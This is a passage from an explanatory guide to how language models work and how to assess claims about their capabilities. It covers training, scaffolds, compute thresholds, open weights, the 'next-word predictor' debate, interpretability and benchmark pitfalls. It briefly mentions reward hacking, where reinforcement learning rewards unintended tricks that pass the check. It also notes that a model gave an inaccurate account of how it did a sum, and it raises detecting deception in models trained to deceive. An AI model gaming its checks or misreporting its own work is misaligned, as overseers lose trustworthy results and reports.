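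Models trained this way tend to write out long chains of reasoning, check their work and try another approach when the first one fails, because attempts that do so succeed more often. They also get better at long tasks that involve using a computer. But the training rewards anything that passes the check, including tricks the developer didn't intend.

### How much each stage contributes

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most AI methods are mainly ways of using the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist and wants companies to base shared safety limits partly on pretraining loss. Raschka similarly says that pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the software around the model lets it apply the knowledge.

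Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replies that pretraining loss can't detect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and backs this up with scores on an index that Anthropic built from many capability tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary of the reply, lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

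| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts best of the four but scores 12 points lower than o3. Three Claude Sonnet models also have nearly identical losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140. Radar Digital cautions that the index scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps may not mean much, though the 22-point gap between o3 and GPT-4o is large.

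These figures don't refute Pachocki, since reinforcement learning can only build on attempts the model can produce. But "access" seems too weak a word, because after many rounds of training a model may reliably carry out a chain of steps that its base model would almost never complete.

The timing of recent progress is also consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its own capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and companies turned to reinforcement learning. Timing alone can't prove the cause, especially since companies were also changing other things.

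Training a model is easier when a computer can score its answers. A computer can check a proof or run a program, but it can't so easily check whether legal advice was wise. This gives some reason to doubt that a model brilliant at mathematics will soon be equally good at everything else, as people often infer. The inference may turn out to be right, because some of the skill does carry over and developers are looking for ways to score work that is harder to check, but it still needs evidence from the other field.

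### What happens when the model runs

Running a trained model is called inference. The parameters normally don't change during inference, so a model doesn't learn from a conversation the way it learned from its training data. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction affects later answers because it is now part of the text the model receives. A model's context window is the most text it can take in at once, including its own output. When a chatbot seems to remember a user from last month, the software has usually saved notes and put them into the context window. A company may also use conversations to train a later model. The claim that a chatbot "learns from everything you tell it" could refer to any of these, and they have different consequences for privacy.

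A model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each token, however hard the question is, so it has to produce more tokens to do more calculation. A reasoning model therefore writes out its working before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add two numbers it has already written. On a hard problem, the working may run to many thousands of tokens.

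Developers often let users choose how much of this to pay for. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that in the company's tests, Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort. A claim that one model beats another is therefore incomplete without the effort setting used for each, and a buyer should also ask what each answer cost.

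A language model can only produce tokens, so it needs other software to act on the world. This software is the scaffold, or harness. Suppose someone asks an AI agent to fix a fault in a program:

1. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of tools, with instructions for using them.
2. The model outputs a request to open a certain file.
3. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the context window.
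4. The model outputs a correction and a request to run the tests.
5. The scaffold makes the change, runs the tests and adds the results. If a test fails, the model tries again.

The scaffold controls which files the model can reach, whether a person has to approve each action, and when to stop. A headline saying that an AI "deleted a company's database" therefore leaves out that the model only generated a request for the deletion, and that somebody had connected it to a tool that could carry it out.

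A scaffold can also make a model look more capable by giving it several attempts. If a model solves a certain kind of problem 20% of the time, and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. This is a real gain if the scaffold can identify the right answer, for example by running tests. Otherwise, the user has ten answers and doesn't know which to trust.

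Some scaffolds run several agents at once. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a feature of Anthropic's programming tool in which a lead agent divides a job among others that work in parallel. Each agent has its own context window, so together they can handle more material than one agent could. But they may all be copies of one model, with the same parameters and blind spots. If a vendor says that 12 agents reviewed a document and agreed, that may be much weaker evidence than the agreement of 12 people.

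### The model and the product

ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-4o was one of the models it ran on. Besides one or more models, a product typically includes tools, filters, saved notes and hidden instructions that the company adds to the start of every conversation. The company can change any of these other parts without retraining a model, so a chatbot can behave differently from one week to the next while the model's parameters stay the same.

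When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it described GPT-5 as a "unified system" that chooses when to answer quickly and when to think for longer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) also calls this system a model, which shows how easy it is to confuse the two. Someone who typed an easy-looking question and got a quick, bad answer may not have seen what GPT-5 could do with more time.

People using Fable 5 sometimes get answers from a different model. Anthropic added separate AI systems, called classifiers, to detect possible misuse in requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it and handles the rest of that chat. Anthropic tells users when this happens and admits that the classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests. A biologist who missed the notice and found Fable 5's answers disappointing might have been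 testing Opus 4.8.

The same difficulty affects published scores. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) notes that its comparison scores Fable 5 as a deployed system with such fallbacks. That is the right choice for a customer, who will use the whole system, but it is less helpful to an official who wants to know how dangerous the model would be if somebody stole it and ran it without the classifiers.

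### Scale

The size of a training run depends on the number of parameters and the number of tokens in the training data. Together they largely determine the compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations. For pretraining, a good approximation is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and backpropagation takes about four more. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures for Llama 3 70B, therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100, this would take one chip about 500 years, or 10,000 chips about 18 days.

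Inference skips backpropagation, so it takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. At that rate, the example model would have to process 45 trillion tokens for inference to use as much compute as pretraining did. A popular product can process that many, which gives companies a reason to prefer smaller models trained on more data. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that about 20 training tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, but Llama 3 70B was trained on more than 200 per parameter.

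A common design called a mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the rule should count only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Putting 671 billion in the formula would overstate the compute by a factor of 18. Anyone who ranks models by "number of parameters" should say whether they are counting all the parameters or only those used for each token.

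Scale attracts attention because its effects are fairly regular. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) describes scaling laws, by which performance improves predictably as the data and computation used in training increase. The laws predict loss most reliably. They are much less useful for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill, and the amount of computation used doesn't show how good the data were.

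According to Kaplan's reply to OpenAI, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That limit is only about 16 times the compute of the example above. This makes it harder to defend using compute as a measure of how capable a model is, as many people have done. backslashN (2026) adds in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure includes post-training. A reply there points out that the very largest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of the models.

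Kaplan attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, which here means any improvement in method that gets more out of the same compute. Examples include a better way to update the parameters, a more efficient design or a better choice of training text. As an invented example, suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations would take 3 × 10²⁵ a year later and 10²⁵ the year after that. Companies generally use the saved compute to train a stronger model instead.

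This matters for laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute. Better algorithms can bring a powerful model below a limit of 10²⁶ operations, so a legislator who says that this limit covers all the most powerful models may be wrong. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish gave this warning and that the company has recommended a limit of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, which makes the advice more credible than if it mainly burdened them. The limit would still need lowering again as methods improved, unless the law also covered models based on what they can do.

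Compute still matters, because researchers need it to find the better algorithms. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers need compute to discover which of their ideas work, and that without researchers there would be no experiments worth running. Tadepalli uses a simple model in which the rate of progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling only the compute for experiments would speed up progress by about 37%, and doubling both labour and compute would double it. The exact powers are uncertain, but the model shows why a company might buy many more chips without training a much larger model. The compute rule doesn't count those experiments, so it can't give the full cost of developing a model.

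### Open weights and distillation

A company that releases a model with open weights lets anyone download the model's parameters. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes this from open source, which also requires releasing the training data and code so that others can study how the developer made the model or try to reproduce it. Meta's Llama models have open weights, while the research institute Ai2 releases its OLMo models as open source. Mozilla looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

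When a company says that its model is "open source, so anyone can check it", a reader should ask what it released. With the parameters alone, outsiders can run the model on their own machines, test it, train it further and remove its safeguards. They can't look up whether a certain book or a set of test questions was in its training data. The company can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

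Open models are close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up how much earlier a publicly available closed model had first reached each open model's score. The gap was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, when its weights came out in November 2026, and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model. Raschka notes that the true gaps may be larger, because companies may have had stronger models they hadn't released.

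Distillation is a way to produce a capable model cheaply by training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. If the student is trained on the teacher's probabilities, it learns from the river example that "closed" is the best continuation, that "flooded" is reasonable and that "wet" is just about possible. Ordinary text would have included only one of the three. A developer who has access only to the teacher's written answers can still train the student to imitate those. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems worked by its R1 model, to train several much smaller models to reason well.

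A start-up may truthfully claim that it matched a famous model for a hundredth of the cost. But if it used distillation, which means training its own model on the famous model's outputs, then its figure leaves out what someone else paid to build the famous model. The low cost doesn't show that the start-up could have built such a model from scratch.

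## What can be inferred from knowing how a model works?

The most common conclusion people draw from learning how a language model produces text is that it can't reason or discover anything, because it only predicts the next word. People who hold this view sometimes call language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021 for systems that string words together by probability without any grasp of their meaning.

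### "It only predicts the next word"

The argument has three premises:

1. Developers train a language model to predict the next token.
2. A system trained in this way learns only which words tend to follow which.
3. Reasoning and discovery require more than that.

If all three premises were true, language models couldn't reason or discover anything. The premise about training is accurate for pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning, which rewards whole attempts at a problem. The premise about what the system learns is a bigger mistake, because a training objective determines which outputs get rewarded but not how the network produces them.

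Suppose the training text contains a million sums such as "4,817 + 2,968 = 7,785". There are 81 million ways to pair two four-digit numbers, so a model that only memorized which digits followed which would do badly on nearly all the sums it hadn't seen. A method of addition would lower the loss on every sum. Gradient descent may or may not find such a method, but training a model to predict the next token doesn't rule it out. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the idea that a simple objective implies unsophisticated processing as a misconception.

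Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They could work out the positions of the pieces from the network's activations. When they changed the activations to flip a piece, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) cites this and similar experiments as weakening the view that next-token predictors learn only blind correlations.

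Training can even reward a model for preparing words it won't produce until later. Through attention, the model uses what it computed at earlier tokens to predict later ones, so during training an error in predicting the tenth word can change what the model computes at the third. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls this precaching, and distinguishes it from direct learning, in which a model learns a feature because it helps predict the next token.

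Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the general mistake the Redescription Fallacy. A critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as linear algebra or next-token prediction, and concludes from this that it can't have some ability. By the same reasoning, a chess program couldn't beat a grandmaster, since it only adds and compares numbers. Grzankowski (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, adds that next-token prediction can't explain why one model is good at baseball history and another at cooking, because both models do it.

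The training objective still matters, and there is a serious technical case against next-token prediction. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan asked models to find the route to a goal on a map where several paths lead out from one starting point. During training, a model sees the correct route so far and predicts the next stop. After the first stop there is only one way to go, so the model can get almost every prediction right by following the path, without learning how to choose it. With five paths, it picks the right one about a fifth of the time, which is no better than chance. This way of training did cause a failure to plan, but the researchers needed an experiment to establish that, and the same kind of model could learn the task when it wrote the route backwards from the goal.

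### The mathematics of autumn 2026

The conclusion that language models can't discover anything is false, because they have since made major discoveries in mathematics.

On September 8, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced an AI-generated proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. On October 6, the company released hundreds more results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.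 The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct.

The title of Aaronson (2026), *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, is a joke about calling language models "stochastic parrots". The models behind these results still produce one token at a time, so generating text this way can't prevent discovery. Pretraining alone may not have been enough, but that limit wouldn't apply to the systems people use now, which are trained further after pretraining.

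Marcus (2026) objects in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that the AI didn't do it alone, since Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided it for months. This is a good reason not to say that Claude can replace mathematicians. The argument still fails, though, because Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier–Stokes proof is a less clear example because, according to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Tristan Buckmaster, who was working with Alpöge on related problems, asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on their drafts and got no answer.

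A different complaint is that hardly anyone understands the proofs. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) argues that a real proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. Mathematicians have started making the Riemann proof easier to understand. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) offers a 265-page draft guide and links to a version that a team at Anthropic, also using Claude, cut to about 76,000 lines. But even if De Toffoli and Duede are right about what counts as a proof, a model that finds a valid chain of steps nobody had found before has discovered something.

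Anyone who says that none of this is *real* reasoning should name something that a model without real reasoning would fail to do. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* says the debate has gone on for years without "a criterion either side could lose by". A legislator or grant-maker can safely ignore any version of the debate that makes no difference to what a system does.

### Expecting too much

Pretraining on human writing teaches a model a great deal about what people value, but it doesn't settle whose values will guide the model's answers. Optimists also draw the wrong conclusion from knowing how a model works when they argue that training on human writing must give it human values. Such a model can usually identify which of two acts most people would find cruel, but a swindler also knows what victims care about. The training text includes the writing of swindlers, bigots and propagandists,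 and to predict all of it well, a model needs to be able to continue any of it.

Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, point out that everyday writing contains so much racism and misogyny that developers have to adjust models trained on it. Anyone who can remove unwanted views can also insert them. To show this, the researchers gave a version of ChatGPT ten fringe physics papers and told it to treat them as authoritative. On four questions about a basic constant of physics, two physicists gave the ordinary version marks between 6 and 10 out of 10, and the altered version 0 or 1. The researchers hadn't changed any parameters, and choosing the papers took about ten hours. The demonstration concerned scientific opinions rather than values, but both versions had learned from the same human writing, so that writing can't explain why their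 answers differed.

The other optimistic argument is that neural networks can approximate any function, so they will learn any task. As Cotra noted about the theorem behind this, the existence of suitable parameters doesn't mean that training will find them. For some simple tasks, it probably won't. One example is a panel of 100 switches with a lamp that lights when an odd number of 50 particular switches are on. A fairly small network could represent this rule, but training would have to discover which 50 switches matter. On random settings, a rule that uses only 49 of the 50 is correct exactly half the time, the same as guessing. Being nearly right therefore doesn't lower the loss, so gradient descent gets almost no information about which switches matter.

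In 2022 Wies, Levine and Shashua proved that networks can learn rules of this kind if the training examples also show the intermediate steps. So whether a network can learn a task depends partly on what the examples show. It also depends on whether the inputs contain enough information to predict the answer. No network, however large, can predict a fair lottery from past draws. A vendor who cites the theorem to show that a product will learn to predict which employees will resign has not addressed the only part in doubt, whether the company's records contain enough information.

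### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

Sometimes the mechanism does explain a failure. In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's, which seemed bizarre in systems that could write decent essays. They made this mistake because models read tokens, not letters. If the tokenizer cuts the word into "str", "aw" and "berry", the model can learn that "berry" has two r's only from text that discusses or spells out such words.

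This explanation is useful because it can be tested. If someone types the word with spaces between the letters, each letter will usually get its own token, and the model should make fewer mistakes. If the model still miscounts, tokens weren't the only problem, and it may also be bad at counting.

Reading text as tokens makes counting letters harder for a language model, but not impossible. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) mentions in passing, without reporting a test, that models can now count the r's in "strawberry". That word is so famous that a model could have memorized the answer, so a tester should use an obscure or invented word. But a model that still reads tokens can get past the problem by writing the word out one letter at a time and counting the letters, or it can have its scaffold run a line of code.

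### What practitioners don't know

Engineers can look at every parameter in a model, but they can't tell just by looking what method the parameters carry out. So they can't avoid these mistakes by checking the parameters to see what the model can do.

In ordinary software, a programmer chooses each step and usually gives it a name. Gradient descent produces billions of unnamed numbers, and it may find a method that no person would have chosen. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network to do addition on a clock with 113 hours. After a lot of analysis, they found that the network turned the numbers into rotations around a circle and combined them with sines and cosines, although nothing in the training objective specified this method.

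Networks also store more concepts than they have places to put them. Suppose part of a network uses only two numbers to represent three concepts: "Paris" as (1, 0), "rain" as (−0.5, 0.87) and "rhyme" as (−0.5, −0.87). This works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together. But a researcher who looks only at the first number and sees −0.5 can't tell "rain" from "rhyme". In a large model, a concept may be spread over thousands of numbers, each of which also helps to represent many other concepts.

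A forum post called *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* says that practitioners know how training works and how a network is laid out, but not which algorithms it has learned. The author suspects that the public assumes somebody programmed each of ChatGPT's abilities. Several commenters thought "no idea" was an exaggeration. One pointed out that people fly in planes without understanding weather or rocket exhaust in full detail. The same commenter added that some predictions about language models are easy, such as that any model good at chess has had plenty of chess in its training data. The objection seems right, but forecasters have long checked their predictions against the weather, whereas a new model may have abilities that nobody has tested yet.

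Interpretability researchers try to fill the gap, and in some cases they have succeeded. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) reviews their findings and concludes that models can't be reduced to a single type of mechanism, such as retrieving memorised fragments. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible ending. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". So at least one model plans ahead when it writes verse.

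"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" examines how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the 1, as schoolchildren do, which was a poor account of what had happened inside the network.

These methods have large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their technique gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it showed only part of what the model was doing. The newer method from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, which turns activations into English, is much easier to read, but researchers still have to check its passages by other means. As of 2026, researchers can often show that a model represents a certain thing and that changing the representation changes the output, but they can't list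 everything a large model has learned. If a company says that its researchers looked inside a model and found no sign of deception, a reader should ask whether the same method finds deception in models deliberately trained to deceive.

### How to use what one knows

Knowing how a model works is most useful for ruling out impossible explanations and suggesting what to test. Suppose a lawyer says that a chatbot knew about a court ruling from September. If the model's training data ended in June and it had no search tool, it can't have learned of the ruling from training or search. Either someone put the text into the context window or the model guessed. A judge can work this out without testing the model's abilities, but has to know which tools were connected. For the same reason, *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) recommends that claims about capability and risk specify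 the whole deployed system, not just the pretraining objective.

Few stories are impossible in this strict sense. Most arguments from how a model works show only that a task is likely to be difficult, as with the letters in "strawberry", and developers spend a lot of money getting around difficulties. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) compares a language model to a thermostat, which is "just" a strip of metal that bends with heat. The bending explains how the thermostat responds to temperature, but someone still has to measure the response. If an expert tells a legislator that a model could never design a working drug because it only predicts words, the legislator should ask for the results of attempts to design drugs with a model.

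## How can a non-specialist check a claim about what AI can do?

Most capability claims rest on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A reader can check such a claim by asking seven questions about the benchmark, preferably in order, because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones pointless.

| Question | What a reader needs to know |
|---|---|
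| 1. What exactly did the tester measure? | Nothing technical |
| 2. On which tasks? | Nothing about AI, but something about the field the tasks come from |
| 3. With what scaffold and budget? | Scaffolds, tokens, context windows, effort settings |
| 4. Compared with what? | Nothing technical |
| 5. How many tasks, and how many attempts? | School arithmetic |
| 6. Who ran the test? | Nothing technical |
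| 7. Could the model have seen the answers? | Training data, generalisation |

Only the questions about the set-up and the training data require some knowledge of deep learning. A reader without it can still ask the other five, which are enough to show that many press releases are exaggerated.

### What the score counts

METR publishes a "time horizon" for AI models, which is the length of task a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. People easily misread this as meaning that the model can work alone for 12 hours, or that it can do any job that takes a person 12 hours. A manager who gives the model tasks of that length should expect about half of them to fail, and that assumes they resemble METR's tasks.

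It also matters a great deal whether a test gives partial credit, because without it a model can get most details right and still score low. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led a test called GDP.pdf with only 33.2%. The test has 100 tasks based on long professional documents and 1,275 marking criteria, about 13 per task, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets every criterion for that task. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would complete 0.92¹³, or about 34%, of the tasks.

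The research group Epoch AI gives partial credit when it tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65% on average. This means they earned about two thirds of the available points, not that they did two thirds of the jobs well enough to use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the newer models tested met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. Neither marking rule is wrong, but a buyer needs to know whether nearly correct work would be useful.

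### Whether the tasks match the name

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named after. A test called "medical reasoning" that consists of multiple-choice exam questions may measure recall of textbooks. A model could do well on it and still be poor at questioning a confused patient.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences. About a fifth of the articles never defined what they were measuring. Of the definitions in the rest, 47.8% were contested, as tends to happen with words like "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark was a valid measure. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies published on their own. Pairs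 of reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general picture.

A test can be a fair sample of one skill and a poor sample of a closely related one. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with, so a good score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones. They also find that GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, is generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but they doubt claims that extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

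A non-specialist can check a claim about what AI can do by replacing the name of the ability with a description of the task. For example, "scores 95% on reasoning" might become "got 95% of a set of school word problems right", which is still impressive but supports far fewer conclusions.

An index that combines many benchmarks has the same problem, because somebody chose what to include. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra came first on Epoch AI's index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, it trailed Fable 5.1 by three points. In the Korean news article *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?*, 서 (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's index placed it joint fifth out of 202 models that same month, with the same score as its predecessor. Both rankings could be accurate, because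 the indexes weigh different tasks. An official who wants help with software would do better to look at the software scores than at either total. The South Korean government had used Artificial Analysis's index as part of a competition to choose national AI models. The entrant with the highest index score lost overall, amid a dispute about whether developers were tuning their models to the benchmark.

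### The set-up

A poor set-up can make a capable model look weak, which researchers call under-elicitation. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public tasks of ARC, a puzzle benchmark, in the official scaffold. That scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually dropped older actions too. With a scaffold that kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it, the model scored 38.3% and used a sixth as many output tokens.

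Nobody had retrained the model. A reader who knows that a model's parameters stay fixed while it runs, and that it can use only what is in its context window, can see why deleting its notes would hurt its performance. The case also shows why a low score is usually weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a task without having seen the answer before can do that task, but when a model fails, somebody else may soon get it to succeed.

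Better scaffolds also make claims about progress harder to judge. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects and asks human judges whether the results are at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%. But the newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so the models alone may not account for the whole rise. This matters for forecasting the progress of the models, though not for a freelancer worried about competition.

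The budget is also part of a test's set-up. When Artificial Analysis (2026) found GPT-6 Astra level with Claude Fable 5.1 on its index, Astra had cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 had cost $7.63. Calling the two models equally good would have been accurate about their scores but bad advice for a buyer who didn't check the price, because Fable 5.1 cost more than twice as much per task.

### The comparison

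A score means little without a comparison, and developers can choose whether to compare a model with last year's model, a rival's weakest product or a person. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with human performance in only 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. Where there is one, a reader should ask who the people were and how long they had, because beating online volunteers who had five minutes doesn't show the same ability as beating specialists who had a week.

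Comparisons also become unreliable when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer tell them apart. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. Even a much better model could hardly improve on these scores. Someone who plotted only these scores over the next year would see a flat line and might conclude that progress had stopped. The last few points can also depend on mistakes in the answer key.

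Testers respond by writing harder questions. METR's staff have trouble keeping up. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that it is becoming more difficult to measure how well models can do AI research. Harder questions also make scores difficult to compare, since 60% on the new version of a test may be a better result than 80% on the old one.

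### How many tasks and how many attempts

Suppose a model gets 80 out of 100 questions right. A different set of 100 questions, equally hard, would probably give a slightly different score. To estimate how different, multiply the share it got right by the share it got wrong, divide by the number of questions and take the square root:

√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) = 0.04

If a model scores 80% on a test of 100 questions, chance typically shifts the score by about 4 percentage points. Statisticians conventionally allow about twice that in each direction, which covers roughly 95% of the variation due to chance, so the score is 80 give or take 8. If a rival scores 84 on its own set of 100 questions, the difference could easily be luck. Ruling out luck with the usual confidence would take a gap of about 11 points. When both models answer the same questions, an analyst can compare them question by question,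 and a smaller gap may be enough.

Real tests vary widely in size. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists 3,000 questions for its test of factual knowledge but only 40 for a test of hard physics problems. For a model that gets half of them right, the uncertainty is about 2 points on the knowledge test and 15 on the physics test. Artificial Analysis runs each physics question five times, which reduces the effect of luck from one attempt to the next but not the effect of which 40 questions are in the set.

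By this arithmetic, many record scores are weak evidence of improvement. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports a score of 88.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88.0 for the previous model. A benchmark would need about 6,000 tasks to reduce the uncertainty in one such score to 0.8 points, and a later version of Terminal-Bench has 66. GPT-5.6 Sol may well be better at programming, but these two scores are hardly evidence of it. Readers usually have to do this calculation themselves, because only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

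The number of attempts matters just as much. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent, built on GPT-5, that tried to improve on the methods in published AI research. It beat the starting method in one of 15 attempts, and in that attempt it also beat the human researchers' own solution. A journalist could truthfully write that an AI had outdone experts or that it had failed 14 times out of 15, and a reader would want both facts. Practitioners often report "pass@k", which RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* defines as the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. A high pass@k only helps someone who can tell which attempt succeeded.

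### Who ran the test, and what the model had seen

Developers decide which of their results to publish and which settings to use, so a second measurement by someone else is valuable. Epoch AI also reviews the benchmarks themselves, and a reporter can look up one of its grades in a minute. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that one batch of reviews from October included one benchmark graded "Verified", three graded "Flawed" and four with too little information for a verdict.

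Contamination is harder to check from outside. If the test questions or their answers were in a model's training data, a good score may reflect memory, which makes it a poor guide to how the model will do on new questions. This can happen without cheating, because people post exam questions online and developers collect trillions of tokens of text from the web. Bean and colleagues also describe a subtler version, in which a field spends years trying to beat one benchmark and keeps the methods that happen to suit it, even if no model ever sees an answer.

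The best evidence usually comes from comparing models' scores on old questions with their scores on new ones of the same kind. On new questions resembling GSM8K, models' scores fell significantly. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern on the AIME maths competition. People did better on the 2025 competition than on the 2024 one, which suggests that it was easier, but models did worse on the 2025 questions, which had been online for less time.

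Testers can keep their questions secret to prevent models from training on them. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that 60% of its index now came from tests with private questions or answers. This helps, but outsiders can't look for mistakes in questions they can't see. A reader who can't see the training data or the test can still ask when the questions were written and when the model's training data ended. If the questions came later, the model can't have trained on them.

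### GPT-6.2 Astra's hallucination rate

The 59% rate that Artificial Analysis published for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 is a good figure to practise on. The rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, which can distort comparisons between models. An example with two invented models, each asked 100 questions, shows by how much.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70 | 40 |
| Wrong | 18 | 12 |
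| Declined to answer | 12 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 18 ÷ 30 = 60% | 12 ÷ 60 = 20% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 18% | 12% |
| Wrong, out of answers given | 18 ÷ 88 = 20% | 12 ÷ 52 = 23% |

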